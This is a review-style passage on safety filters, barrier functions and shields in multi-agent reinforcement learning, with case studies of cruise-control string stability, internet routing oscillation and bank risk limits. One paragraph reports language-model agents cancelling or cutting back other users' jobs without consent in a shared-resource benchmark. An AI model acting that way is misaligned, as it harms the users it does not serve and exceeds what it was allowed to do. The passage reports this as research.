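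*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which two simulated patrol agents each had their own barrier filter. In 25,000 training episodes, the filtered agents never collided, while agents trained with the same algorithm but no filters collided 12,634 times. The agents had separate rewards, but these were mostly for keeping a safe distance from each other and from obstacles. Since the filters already ensured that, the rewards gave the agents little reason to try actions the filters would block.

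### Road traffic, and filters with no solution

In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained 15 to 40 simulated vehicles at a time to cross five road layouts, including a roundabout and a tollgate. An upper-level policy chooses a manoeuvre for each vehicle. A lower-level policy then sets the parameters of a quadratic program that carries out the manoeuvre under barrier conditions. All vehicles share the neural networks for both policies, and the upper level learns from the total reward.

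With barriers, between 97% and 99% of the vehicles reached their destinations, compared with 0% to 85% for four learning methods without barriers. Heavier penalties for unsafe driving did not close the gap. At a bottleneck, multiplying the safety penalties by ten lowered the success rate of the best of the four methods from 75% to 66%.

The barriers were necessary but not sufficient for this result. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the barrier program with a standard linear controller, success fell to zero in four layouts and to 14% in the fifth. When they kept the barriers but fixed the program's parameters at the edge of their permitted range, success fell to zero in four layouts and to 52% in the fifth. A vehicle that runs out of time also counts as a failure, so these vehicles may have got stuck rather than crashed.

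A filter can also fail because no permitted action satisfies its condition, as happened in the two-agent network with weak actuators. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, measured how often this causes collisions. They ran ten partly trained driving policies on maps of real roads, with 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre driven. Five filters that constrain only the next time step reduced this to 0.25–1.22. Every remaining collision followed a step at which the filter's optimization problem had no solution.

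These filters limit how much a safety margin may shrink in the next tenth of a second. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres in that time, but needs 16 metres to stop at the hardest braking the simulation allows. Xu and colleagues instead compute B, the smallest margin that would occur if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. Their filter requires

B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) B(current state)

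where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. Braking along the route always satisfies this condition, so the filter never runs out of permitted actions. With this filter there were no collisions in 60 one-minute runs. Throughput rose from 0.87 to 1.20 vehicles per second, since more vehicles got to their exits.

Safety also depends on how two vehicles divide a margin. In one variant, each vehicle kept clear of the other's predicted braking path and used at most half of the permitted decrease in B. If both vehicles depart from their braking paths at once, each can obey this rule while the gap between them shrinks by more than the limit. In 4 of 60 runs, the vehicles reached a state from which braking no longer guaranteed safety, although no collision followed. In the final version, both vehicles measure their movement along the same line, so their shares add up to the permitted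 total.

A vehicle can obey the safety constraint and still gain by making another vehicle brake. In recorded roundabout traffic, the filtered policies shortened the median travel time by 14% compared with human drivers, mostly by entering smaller gaps. In one case a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to let another in. No vehicles collided, and travel times after the merge did not increase. But the median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about four times that of the human drivers. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether such braking grows or dies out as it passes to the cars behind.

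### Policies that imitate a filter

Solving a quadratic program for a whole team can be slow, so some researchers train a neural network to imitate the filter. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) use a graph neural network, which can handle any number of neighbours. Their agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area. The researchers first train the task policy with MAPPO, a standard team-learning algorithm, then freeze it so that the safety network doesn't have to adapt to a changing policy.

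The safety network cut the violation rate from 31.2% to 3.3%, while the share of landmarks reached fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%. A competing method that limits expected cost had a lower violation rate, 2.3%, but reached only 72.7% of the landmarks. The results contradict the abstract's claim of "zero-violation" safety. The paper also defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks reached, which would give 17.1% for the safety network, so it is unclear what the 3.3% measures.

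Imitation matters more if the agents will later run without any filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained up to three robots with a central filter and then removed it. Without it, robots trained with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm, collided in 98% of episodes. The filter had corrected every dangerous action the learner proposed during training, so the learner never saw the consequences of such actions and overvalued them.

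Gadipudi and colleagues' own method learns only from the corrected actions. It also trains the policy to copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collision states, which rarely occur in filtered training. For robots that set their own velocity, they prove that the remaining errors don't accumulate. If the policy breaks the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, and α(h) = αh, then h never falls below −ν/α. With ν = 0.1 metres per second and α = 2 per second, a robot can cross its safety line by at most 5 centimetres.

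With local sensing and no filter, the robots had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes. Their true collision rate could still be about 1 in 600, and this figure combines six different settings. Robots trained with a rival method that also removes the filter after training collided in up to 44% of episodes.

Teams larger than those in training were less safe. Sixteen robots that all crossed the centre of the arena collided in 7% of episodes. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained the policy only to copy the filter, without any reward, the robots collided in 2% of episodes, but 93% of them reached their goals, compared with nearly all when the reward was included. Training with the reward therefore made the policy lose some of the safety it had copied from the filter in conditions outside the training data.

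### Learners that share nothing

Most of these agents share a policy or train with a central value estimate. The agents in Rogalski and Welikala's (2026) *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks* do neither. Four agents move around a network of 50 to 200 nodes, where uncertainty builds up at target nodes until an agent visits them. Each agent has its own reward, neural networks and map, and exchanges nothing with the others.

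A heuristic based on barrier functions blocks moves to nodes whose estimated uncertainty is below 90% of the highest estimate. It has no safety guarantee. With the heuristic, average total uncertainty was 1,736, compared with 2,357 for a centralised learner and 3,006 for the same agents without the heuristic. Agents that moved at random also averaged 3,006, so learning alone had no measurable benefit.

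The agents also neglected parts of the network. The longest gap between visits to a node averaged 1,177 steps, compared with 322 under the centralised learner. The heuristic was meant to prevent this neglect, but Rogalski and Welikala suggest that each agent improved its own neighbourhood instead of exploring.

These figures allow only a rough comparison, because they don't fit the set-up in the paper. The three networks have 8, 17 and 32 targets, and each target's uncertainty is capped at 100, so the total uncertainty averaged across the networks can't exceed 1,900. A gap of 1,177 steps is also impossible in a single 500-step run.

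| Study | Task | Agents | Baseline | Violations (constrained; baseline) | Task performance (constrained; baseline) | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | Crossing five road layouts | 15–40 | Four learners without barriers | 1–3% of vehicles failed; 15–100% | Travel time at the merge, divided by success rate: 165; 669 for the best baseline | Shared |
| Deng and colleagues | Covering landmarks | Not given | MAPPO | 3.3%; 31.2% | 82.9% of landmarks reached; 84.8% | Shared |
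| Xu and colleagues | Roundabout and intersection | 16 and 12 | Same policies, no filter | 0; 1.39 collisions per km | 1.20; 0.87 vehicles per second | Individual, but one shared policy |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Crossing an arena (local sensing) | 1–3 (up to 20 in further tests) | Rival filter-free method | 0; up to 44% of episodes | 93–100% of goals reached; 0–99% | Individual, but one shared policy |
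| Rogalski and Welikala | Monitoring a network | 4 | Same agents, no heuristic | No violation rate; longest gap between visits 1,177 steps; maximum value | Uncertainty 1,736; 3,006 | Individual, nothing shared |

### Missing coupling, conflict and continued learning

None of the five studies disturbs a network at its operating point and measures whether it returns. Most of their tasks have no such point, because the agents travel to goals and then stop or leave. A low collision rate is evidence of joint safety but not of stability. The microgrid and voltage-control simulations measured recovery from disturbances, and the traffic-light study followed separate learners as they kept learning, but none of them measured recovery while separate learners with conflicting rewards kept learning.

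The agents in these tasks also have little physical effect on each other. A robot's acceleration depends on its own motors until it hits something, so a disturbance can spread only through the other robots' reactions. In the two-agent network with coupling 2, by contrast, a disturbance grew even though neither agent acted. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) assumes that each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and notes that most multi-agent test environments have this property. It leaves coupled dynamics to future work.

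*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that local constraints give global safety under a related assumption, that each agent's control input affects only that agent's dynamics. If every agent then satisfies its own collision constraints, no pair collides. The two-agent network also meets this assumption, and with unlimited effort it was safe but not stable.

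Performance can be much lower when agents are physically joined. In *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a team carries one payload that must not touch any obstacle. The best method delivered the payload safely in 35.6% of episodes with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. That method adjusts a penalty on the shared constraint and has no barrier filter, so the physical connection may explain only part of the low success rates.

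Three rows of the table use individual rewards, but these conflict only mildly. Xu's vehicles and Gadipudi's robots compete for space while trying to avoid the same collisions, and Rogalski and Welikala reward each agent mainly for lowering its own estimate of everyone's uncertainty. Sharing one policy also rules out separate learners changing at different times and in different directions, a case that matters for self-interested owners.

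Few of the experiments let learning continue after deployment. Xu and colleagues came closest, training their policies further on the same roads and on unfamiliar ones with the filter running. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. Afterwards, even without the filter, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. A filter can evidently protect vehicles while their shared policy changes, which agrees with the theory of forward invariance. The test doesn't show whether vehicles with separate policies would settle into stable behaviour.

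The experiments also don't include an agent that breaks the rules while the others keep them. Xu and colleagues assume that every vehicle cooperates and broadcasts its state and route without delay, and they leave mixed traffic with human drivers to future work. Gadipudi and colleagues remove the filter from all the robots at once. The resulting 98% collision rate suggests that it would be dangerous for owners to switch filters off after training, but it doesn't show how well a compliant robot would fare among robots without filters.

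### Separate penalties and joint contracts

Designers often replace a hard constraint with a penalty for breaking it, and each learner adjusts its own penalty. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues argue that if agents adjust their penalties independently, the team may still break a constraint they share. They say this in their introduction and don't test it separately, but a small example shows how it can happen.

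Suppose two units each want the whole capacity of a line, which is 1. A learning unit sets a price λ on overloading the line and draws 1 − λ, or nothing if λ is above 1. After each round, it raises its price by 1.2 times the overload or lowers it by 1.2 times the spare capacity, but never below zero. If one unit learns while the other draws a steady 0.5, the learner's draw soon settles at 0.5. If both learn, starting from a price of zero, their total draw alternates forever between 2 and 0.

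The average draw equals the capacity, so a constraint on the average is satisfied even though the line is overloaded half the time. Each unit corrects the entire overload as if it were alone, so together they overcorrect. For n units to converge, the correction factor must be below 2/n, which for two units means below 1 instead of 1.2. The same problem occurs with inverters on a shared connection.

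Amaya-Corredor and colleagues respond by having agents exchange messages before they act. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) takes another approach, certifying the local rules together. It starts from shields, programs that block any action that could lead to a violation. In its example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the outcome is unsafe only if both choose 1. The team earns most when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0.

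If each agent's shield must be safe whatever the other agent does, both shields have to block action 1, and the team loses its best option. A contract can recover that option. Agent 2 promises always to choose 0, so agent 1's shield can permit both actions. More generally, a contract gives each agent a local obligation, and the obligations together must imply the global rule.

The agents' obligations can depend on each other, so checking them one at a time risks circular reasoning. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole contract at once. Their program combines a finite model of the environment with a monitor for each obligation, then rules out behaviour that could lead to a violation until every combination of the remaining permitted actions is safe. Each agent then needs only its own list of permitted actions. During learning, another algorithm tries different certified contracts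 and favours those with the highest team reward. Adalat and colleagues tested the approach in six cooperative environments.

Self-interested agents come into conflict over which contract to use. Suppose each agent earns more when it chooses 1, so each prefers the contract that restricts the other. Either contract is safe if both agents use it, but if each installs the shield from its preferred contract, both shields permit 1 and the unsafe combination becomes possible. Somebody must therefore choose one contract for everyone and prevent agents from replacing their shields. The method also needs a finite model of the environment, which is hard to build for a network whose equations nobody knows well.

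### Language-model agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator serving all the users. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes. When 4 to 16 users shared a computing budget, teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that couldn't communicate. Many agents in large teams never acted. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models also cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, and episodes where this happened usually scored higher. In the clinic scenarios, giving every agent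 three local rules, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learners in a physical network. The language models didn't update their policies between rounds to earn more reward, so the experiment can't show whether learning settles. Many of the failures came from inaction or poor priorities, whereas a reward-maximising controller may fail by acting too strongly. The scores measure completed work and honoured requests, and the system has no operating point to return to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that interactions between language-model agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address,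 but they don't claim that their framework applies to narrower reinforcement-learning systems.

### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test needs agents that affect each other physically, have conflicting rewards and never stop learning. A ring of ten agents would be enough:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + c(x_{i−1} + x_{i+1}) + u_i

Each state x_i must stay between −1 and 1, each effort u_i between −0.5 and 0.5, and every agent has its own barrier filter with α(h) = h. The coupling c is the main variable. If the agents propose no effort, the equations already give the answer:

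- Below c = 0.5, the ring returns to zero by itself.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, the filters keep every state within its limits, but a disturbance common to all the agents doesn't die out.
- Above 0.75, the filters run out of effort and such a disturbance pushes the states past their limits.

Researchers could use these cases to check the simulation before any learning starts. They could then give each agent the reward

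r_i = −x_i² − ρu_i² + w x_i(x_{i+1} − x_{i−1})

where ρ is the price of effort and w sets the strength of the conflict. Through the last term, each agent gains what its neighbours lose. These terms add up to zero over the whole ring, so raising w increases the conflict without changing the total reward for any given states and efforts. A comparison group would learn from that total, which would separate the effect of self-interest from the difficulty of the task.

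Each agent would learn with its own network, without a shared policy or a central value estimate. The experiment would need a separate measurement for each kind of stability:

- For joint safety, record how long any state is outside its limits and how often a filter has no solution.
- For state stability, copy the ring at regular intervals, freeze the policies in the copy, disturb its state and see whether it returns. Repeat the disturbance in the ring that is still learning, because switching between stabilising policies can itself cause instability.
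- For learning stability, track how far the policies move late in training, from many different starting policies.

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs per setting would have a 95% chance of showing it at least once. The same runs could compare barrier filters with the minimum-gain rule, which here requires each agent's feedback gain to exceed 2c − 1. Testing the energy account would require changing the coupling to c(x_{i−1} − x_{i+1}), because the original coupling can create energy and that theorem therefore doesn't cover it.

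With w = 0, the agents should learn from the penalty on x_i² to add the missing damping if the penalty on effort is small enough. The ring should then recover from small disturbances even when c is somewhat above 0.5. Raising w in steps would show how much the agents can conflict before the ring stops recovering, and whether the filters still keep the states within their limits when it does. Switching off one agent's filter partway through would show how much staying within those limits depends on every agent using its filter.

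## Evidence from deployed systems: cruise control, internet routing and bank risk limits

Cars on a motorway, companies that carry internet traffic and banks that trade the same assets each follow their own rules within a network. Most of these agents do not learn by reinforcement, and the few road controllers that did had stopped learning before engineers put them on the road. These systems therefore provide evidence about how local rules affect the whole network, but not about whether learning agents settle. Unlike most of the simulated robots, these agents affect each other strongly and have owners with separate interests.

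### When a small slowdown grows

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the speed to keep that gap safe. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, describe it with a simple rule for a car's acceleration:

dv/dt = k₁(s − η − τv) + k₂(v_ahead − v)

The car's speed is v, s is the gap to the car ahead, η is the gap it keeps when stationary and τ is the desired time gap in seconds. The gain k₁ sets how strongly the car reacts to an error in the gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, any positive gains bring the follower back to its desired gap.

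String stability is a stricter requirement, that a disturbance must not grow as it passes from car to car. Suppose the speed of the car ahead swings up and down at a frequency of ω radians per second. The follower's speed then swings by this many times as much:

|Γ(ω)| = √[ (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + ω²(k₂ + k₁τ)²) ]

A line of identical cars is string stable if this factor is at most 1 at every frequency, which works out to

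k₁τ² + 2k₂τ ≥ 2.

With both gains at 0.5 and a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the left side is only 1.03. A swing in speed that repeats every 13 seconds grows by 11% from each car to the next, so a swing of 1 metre per second becomes 2.6 metres per second by the ninth follower. A time gap of 1.24 seconds would be enough to prevent this.

Small-gain conditions don't rule out this growth, because a line of cars has no loops.

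### Tests of commercial cars

In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most of the tests, one car followed a lead car through planned speed changes. The researchers fitted the rule above to each car at its shortest and longest gap settings, adding a sensor delay of up to a second. All seven cars were string unstable at both settings.

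None of the cars came close to meeting the condition. Without the delay, the condition requires a value of at least 2, and the published values give between 0.30 and 0.89. Including the delay makes the requirement stricter.

The researchers then drove seven cars of the same model in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest gap setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead, and the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off. The drop in speed grew from 6 to 25 mph along the line, or by about 23% per car. No car hit another, so the local safety rule held even though the line amplified the disturbance.

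For the other six car models, the conclusion is based on fitted equations. The one check suggests that these equations underestimate the slowdown, since they predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph. The car models also differ a lot: in simulations of the same slowdown, one model's cruise control switched off in any line of more than four vehicles, while another's kept working in lines of up to 15.

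Later tests mostly gave the same result. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025) review these tests in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* and conclude that current commercial systems are not string stable. Makridis and colleagues found clear instability in five cars from four manufacturers on a Swedish test track, with reaction times of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues also found instability in ten cars in Hungary. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars for almost 500 kilometres on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable.

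The studies disagree mainly about whether longer time gaps promote string stability. In the OpenACC database of car-following tests they did, whereas Gunter's seven cars were unstable even at their longest setting. Both findings may be right, because a short test can make an unstable car look stable. In Gunter's simulations, disturbances grew much more slowly at the long setting for the car model used in the platoon test, and the earlier study of a luxury electric car found that an unstable system can still damp some disturbances in lines of moderate length.

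It is less clear whether cruise control is worse than human driving, and Gunter and colleagues explicitly leave the comparison open. Zhou, Jin and colleagues argue that it is worse in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026). In their experiment, 25 human drivers in a line damped out small disturbances, while a simulated line of cars with commercial cruise control developed six stop-and-go waves. They attribute the difference to human drivers leaving disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds. But they compared a real line with a simulated one, and human drivers have produced such waves on their own in several other experiments. In the best known, by Sugiyama and colleagues in 2008, 22 drivers on a circular track tried to keep a steady flow, but a jam formed.

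Manufacturers could fix the problem by lengthening the time gap between cars, but longer gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. With the gains of the car in the platoon test, the condition requires a gap of about 2.5 seconds even without sensor delay, while the international standard for these systems covers gaps of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds. Reacting more strongly to speed differences also helps but makes the ride less comfortable, and Korbmacher and colleagues blame the instability on manufacturers putting comfort first. Radio links between cars are another solution. Milanés and Shladover tested a line of four cars with and without them, and it was string stable only with them.

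### Cars trained to smooth traffic

One well-designed car can offset several bad ones because the growth factors along a line of cars multiply. For example, a car that halves a swing offsets six cars that each increase it by 11%. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a demonstration on a circular track, where one automated car among 22 removed the waves that the human drivers had created.

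In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one of them, with a hand-designed controller, dissipated a stop-and-go wave. Most of the others used a policy that Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues trained in simulation and describe in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024). Its reward penalised hard acceleration, unsafe or excessive gaps, and fuel consumption averaged over a group of vehicles. The group fuel term rewarded the policy for helping the traffic behind it, which a purely self-interested objective would not do.

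The policy was also only partly local, because a central server gave each car a target speed based on traffic further ahead. The server was offline for about ten minutes on one day and responded slowly or not at all on the next. A separate limit kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 5 mph above or 15 mph below the car's recent speed.

Nobody knows what the traffic would have done without the automated cars, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles at different distances behind them. Close behind an automated car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel, but they also drove more slowly on average, which by itself lowers the fuel burned per second. The researchers call these results preliminary. Their headline figure, a 9% gain in fuel economy, comes from a simulation in which 4% of the cars were automated.

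In simulations, the low-speed policy raised fuel economy by up to 23% in a stop-and-go wave but cut speeds by 28% when the road was clear. Jang and colleagues therefore used it only below 60 mph and switched to a second policy above that.

### Speed limits that depend on the next sign

A learned policy has set the speed limits shown on signs along the same motorway since March 2024. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assessed this deployment, which has 67 controllers that each set a limit between 30 and 70 mph every 30 seconds. The controllers all use the same policy, trained in simulation, and each receives data only on nearby traffic and the limit set by the next sign down the road.

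The main constraint is that a sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next sign down the road. If the sign nearest a jam shows 30 mph, the signs before it can show at most 40, 50 and 60. The controllers set their speeds in order, starting furthest down the road, so each has the next sign's speed before setting its own. There is always a permitted speed, because 30 mph is never too high. Setting speeds in order also avoids the conflict that separately chosen safety contracts can cause.

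Other rules correct the result, for instance by keeping the speeds on the signs close to the actual traffic speed. On signs with the standard 70 mph maximum, the learned choice needed no correction about 98% of the time, but only 87% in the eastbound rush hour. When traffic ahead was slower than 30 mph, the learned system gave drivers the right warning in 89% of cases, compared with 74% for the fixed rules it replaced.

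The effect on crashes is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month at times and places where the signs lowered the limit, or would have. They rose from 23.6 to 26.5 at other times and places, so the total barely changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The 26% reduction reported in the abstract appears to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the learned system ran for less than four months of the second year, and fixed rules controlled the signs for the rest.

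The deployment also provides little evidence about stability. The road authority wanted limits that drivers could easily understand, which ruled out designs meant to break up traffic waves.

### Routes that never settle

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately owned networks. Each uses the Border Gateway Protocol to send its neighbours a list of the destinations it can reach and the path to each. Each network then chooses among the paths it receives according to its own policy, which often depends more on cost than on distance. The protocol's one local rule is that a network must reject any path that already passes through it.

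That rule prevents loops but doesn't ensure that the networks' choices settle. Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, call a set of choices stable if every network has its highest-ranked path among those its neighbours currently offer. This is a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, and some combinations of policies have none.

Suppose networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination. Network 1 prefers to go through 2, network 2 through 3, and network 3 through 1, but only if that neighbour is using its direct link. Otherwise, each network uses its own direct link.

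| Stage | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Direct | Direct | Direct | 1 switches to the path through 2 |
| A | Through 2 | Direct | Direct | 2 switches to the path through 3, so 1 has to go direct |
| B | Direct | Through 3 | Direct | 3 switches to the path through 1, so 2 has to go direct |
| C | Direct | Direct | Through 1 | 1 switches to the path through 2, so 3 has to go direct, as in stage A |

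Each switch gives a network a path it prefers, and the cycle never ends. In a stable arrangement, networks using direct paths would have to alternate around the ring with networks using indirect paths, which is impossible with three networks. Four networks with the same kind of policy would have two stable arrangements, so adding or removing one network can determine whether the others settle.

Griffin and colleagues trace the problem to a "dispute wheel", a ring of networks in which each prefers a path through the next network to its own path. They prove that if no dispute wheel exists, there is exactly one stable set of paths and the networks always reach it. But checking for a wheel requires knowing every network's policies. Even deciding whether a stable set exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large networks. They also give an example with only one stable set, where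 the failure of a single link leaves none.

### Two local rules and an assumption about everyone

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, avoid this check by using the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry each other's traffic for free. In outline, each network follows two rules:

- Prefer any path through a customer to any path through a peer or provider.
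- Tell customers about every path in use, but tell peers and providers only about paths to the network itself and its customers.

Each network can follow these rules by looking only at its own contracts. The guarantee also assumes that, across all the networks' contracts, no chain leads from a customer to its provider, then to that provider's provider, and eventually back to the first customer.

With this assumption, customer paths settle first, from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, because a network's customer paths depend only on its customers' choices. Paths through peers settle next, because peers pass on only customer paths. Provider paths settle last, from the top down.

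The three-network example shows why the assumption matters. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, each must prefer its direct link unless the next network in the ring is also its customer. The cycle could then occur only if network 2 were a customer of 1, 3 of 2, and 1 of 3, which the assumption rules out. If the destination is instead a provider or peer, each network may offer its direct path only to customers, so the cycle would need a ring of contracts in the other direction, which is also ruled out. If the three networks are peers of one another, they all use their direct links and do not switch.

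Networks usually have a financial reason to follow these rules without enforcement, because sending traffic through a customer earns them money and sending it through a provider costs them money. Some networks make exceptions, for example by preferring a peer when their link to a customer is congested. If several networks make such exceptions, the guarantee can fail.

It is uncertain how often policy conflicts cause trouble in practice. Griffin and colleagues noted in 2002 that nobody knew whether such conflicts had caused any of the routing instability operators had observed. The theory shows what can go wrong and a way to prevent it, but the internet's continued operation is weak evidence for these rules because nobody outside the networks can see all their contracts and policies.

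### Risk limits that force everyone to sell

A bank's value-at-risk is an estimate of the loss it will exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. A limit on this number keeps the bank's possible losses small compared with its equity, which is its assets minus its debts. Banks use such limits internally, and regulators have based capital requirements on them since the 1990s. Jón Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand argued in 2004 that the limits can destabilise a market, because each bank assumes its trades don't affect prices, when its sales and those of other banks do move them.

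Suppose ten banks each hold 1,000 worth of the same asset, funded by 50 of equity and 950 of debt. Each bank estimates its value-at-risk at 2.5% of its holding, or 25. Its value-at-risk limit is half its equity, also 25, so every bank is exactly at its limit.

The price now falls by 1%. Each bank loses 10, which leaves it with equity of 40 and a limit of 20, and that limit allows a holding of only 800. The holding is worth 990, so each bank must sell 190, or 1,900 in total. If every 1,000 of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, the price falls by another 0.95%, which causes further losses and sales. If each round of sales goes through before the price reacts, the price ends up 3.5% below its starting level, and each bank has equity of about 23. If no bank had sold, the price would have fallen by only 1% and each bank would still have equity of 40.

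A single bank under the same limit would have sold 190 and lowered the price by less than 0.1%. The rule becomes dangerous when many banks with similar holdings follow it at once, even if each obeys it perfectly. A bank that ignored the limit while the other nine sold would do even worse, with equity of about 20, so each bank has a reason to sell once the others do.

Volatility makes the feedback stronger. If the first fall led the banks to raise their estimate from 2.5% to 3%, each would have to sell 323 instead of 190, and the price would fall by another 1.6%, more than the original shock. In simulations of otherwise identical markets, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand found that value-at-risk limits made prices more volatile and the effects of bad shocks larger and longer-lasting.

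Some evidence from banks fits this mechanism. Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin reported in 2014 that large banks and securities firms borrowed less relative to their equity when their value-at-risk per dollar of assets rose, as it did in the 2008 crisis. Banks managing their borrowing to a value-at-risk limit would do the same. But lenders also became less willing to lend in the crisis, so we can't tell from this pattern how much of the selling came from the limits.

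Philippe Jorion raised two objections in 2002. Large American banks' trading revenues were only weakly correlated, which suggests they held different positions and wouldn't all have to sell the same assets. The official capital requirement also used a 60-day average of value-at-risk, so it reacted slowly. Both objections are weaker in crises than in calm markets, because correlations can rise in a crisis. A bank's internal limits can also bind much faster than the official requirement.

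Without a limit, the banks in the example might have borrowed enough to hold assets of 2,000 each, and a 2.5% fall would have wiped out their equity. A limit can make the system safer before a shock by reducing borrowing, but less stable afterward by forcing sales. After 2008, regulators tried to keep borrowing down while reducing forced sales. They based part of the capital requirement on a past period of stress, so that it changes less with current volatility, and added a capital buffer that national authorities can raise in good times and release in bad ones.

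### Which local rules allowed for the coupling

| System | Local rule | How the rule allows for effects on others | Result for the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cruise control | Keep a set time gap | It doesn't | Small slowdowns grew in nearly all tests |
| Traffic-smoothing cars | Learned speed setting within limits | Training penalised a group's fuel use | Less variation close behind the cars; preliminary |
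| Learned speed limits | At most 10 mph above the next sign | Each sign reads the next sign's choice | Better warnings; effect on waves untested |
| Free choice of internet routes | Reject paths that loop | It doesn't, beyond preventing loops | Choices can cycle for ever |
| Gao and Rexford's routing rules | Prefer customers and restrict which paths to pass on | They limit how one choice can affect another | Choices settle if the contracts form no ring |
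| Value-at-risk limits | Keep possible losses below a share of equity | They take prices as given | Simultaneous sales can deepen a price fall |

The rules that ignored the coupling between agents all worked locally. The cars avoided collisions, the networks avoided routing loops, and the banks in the example stayed within their risk limits after each sale.

Cruise control should be the easiest of the three systems to fix, because a manufacturer can test its own car for string stability without knowing what other cars do. If every car's amplification factor is at most 1, no mixture of them amplifies a swing. But buyers have little incentive to choose a car that damps waves, because they accept a longer gap or a rougher ride while most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind. Networks, by contrast, usually profit from following Gao and Rexford's routing rules, but none can verify the assumption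 about everyone's contracts that the rules depend on.

Banks have neither advantage. In the example, each bank adds 0.095 to the ratio of the second price fall to the first, so ten banks give a ratio of 0.95 and an eleventh pushes it above 1. The safe limit for one bank therefore depends on how many others hold the same asset and how much they have borrowed. A regulator can find this out, but a single bank usually can't.
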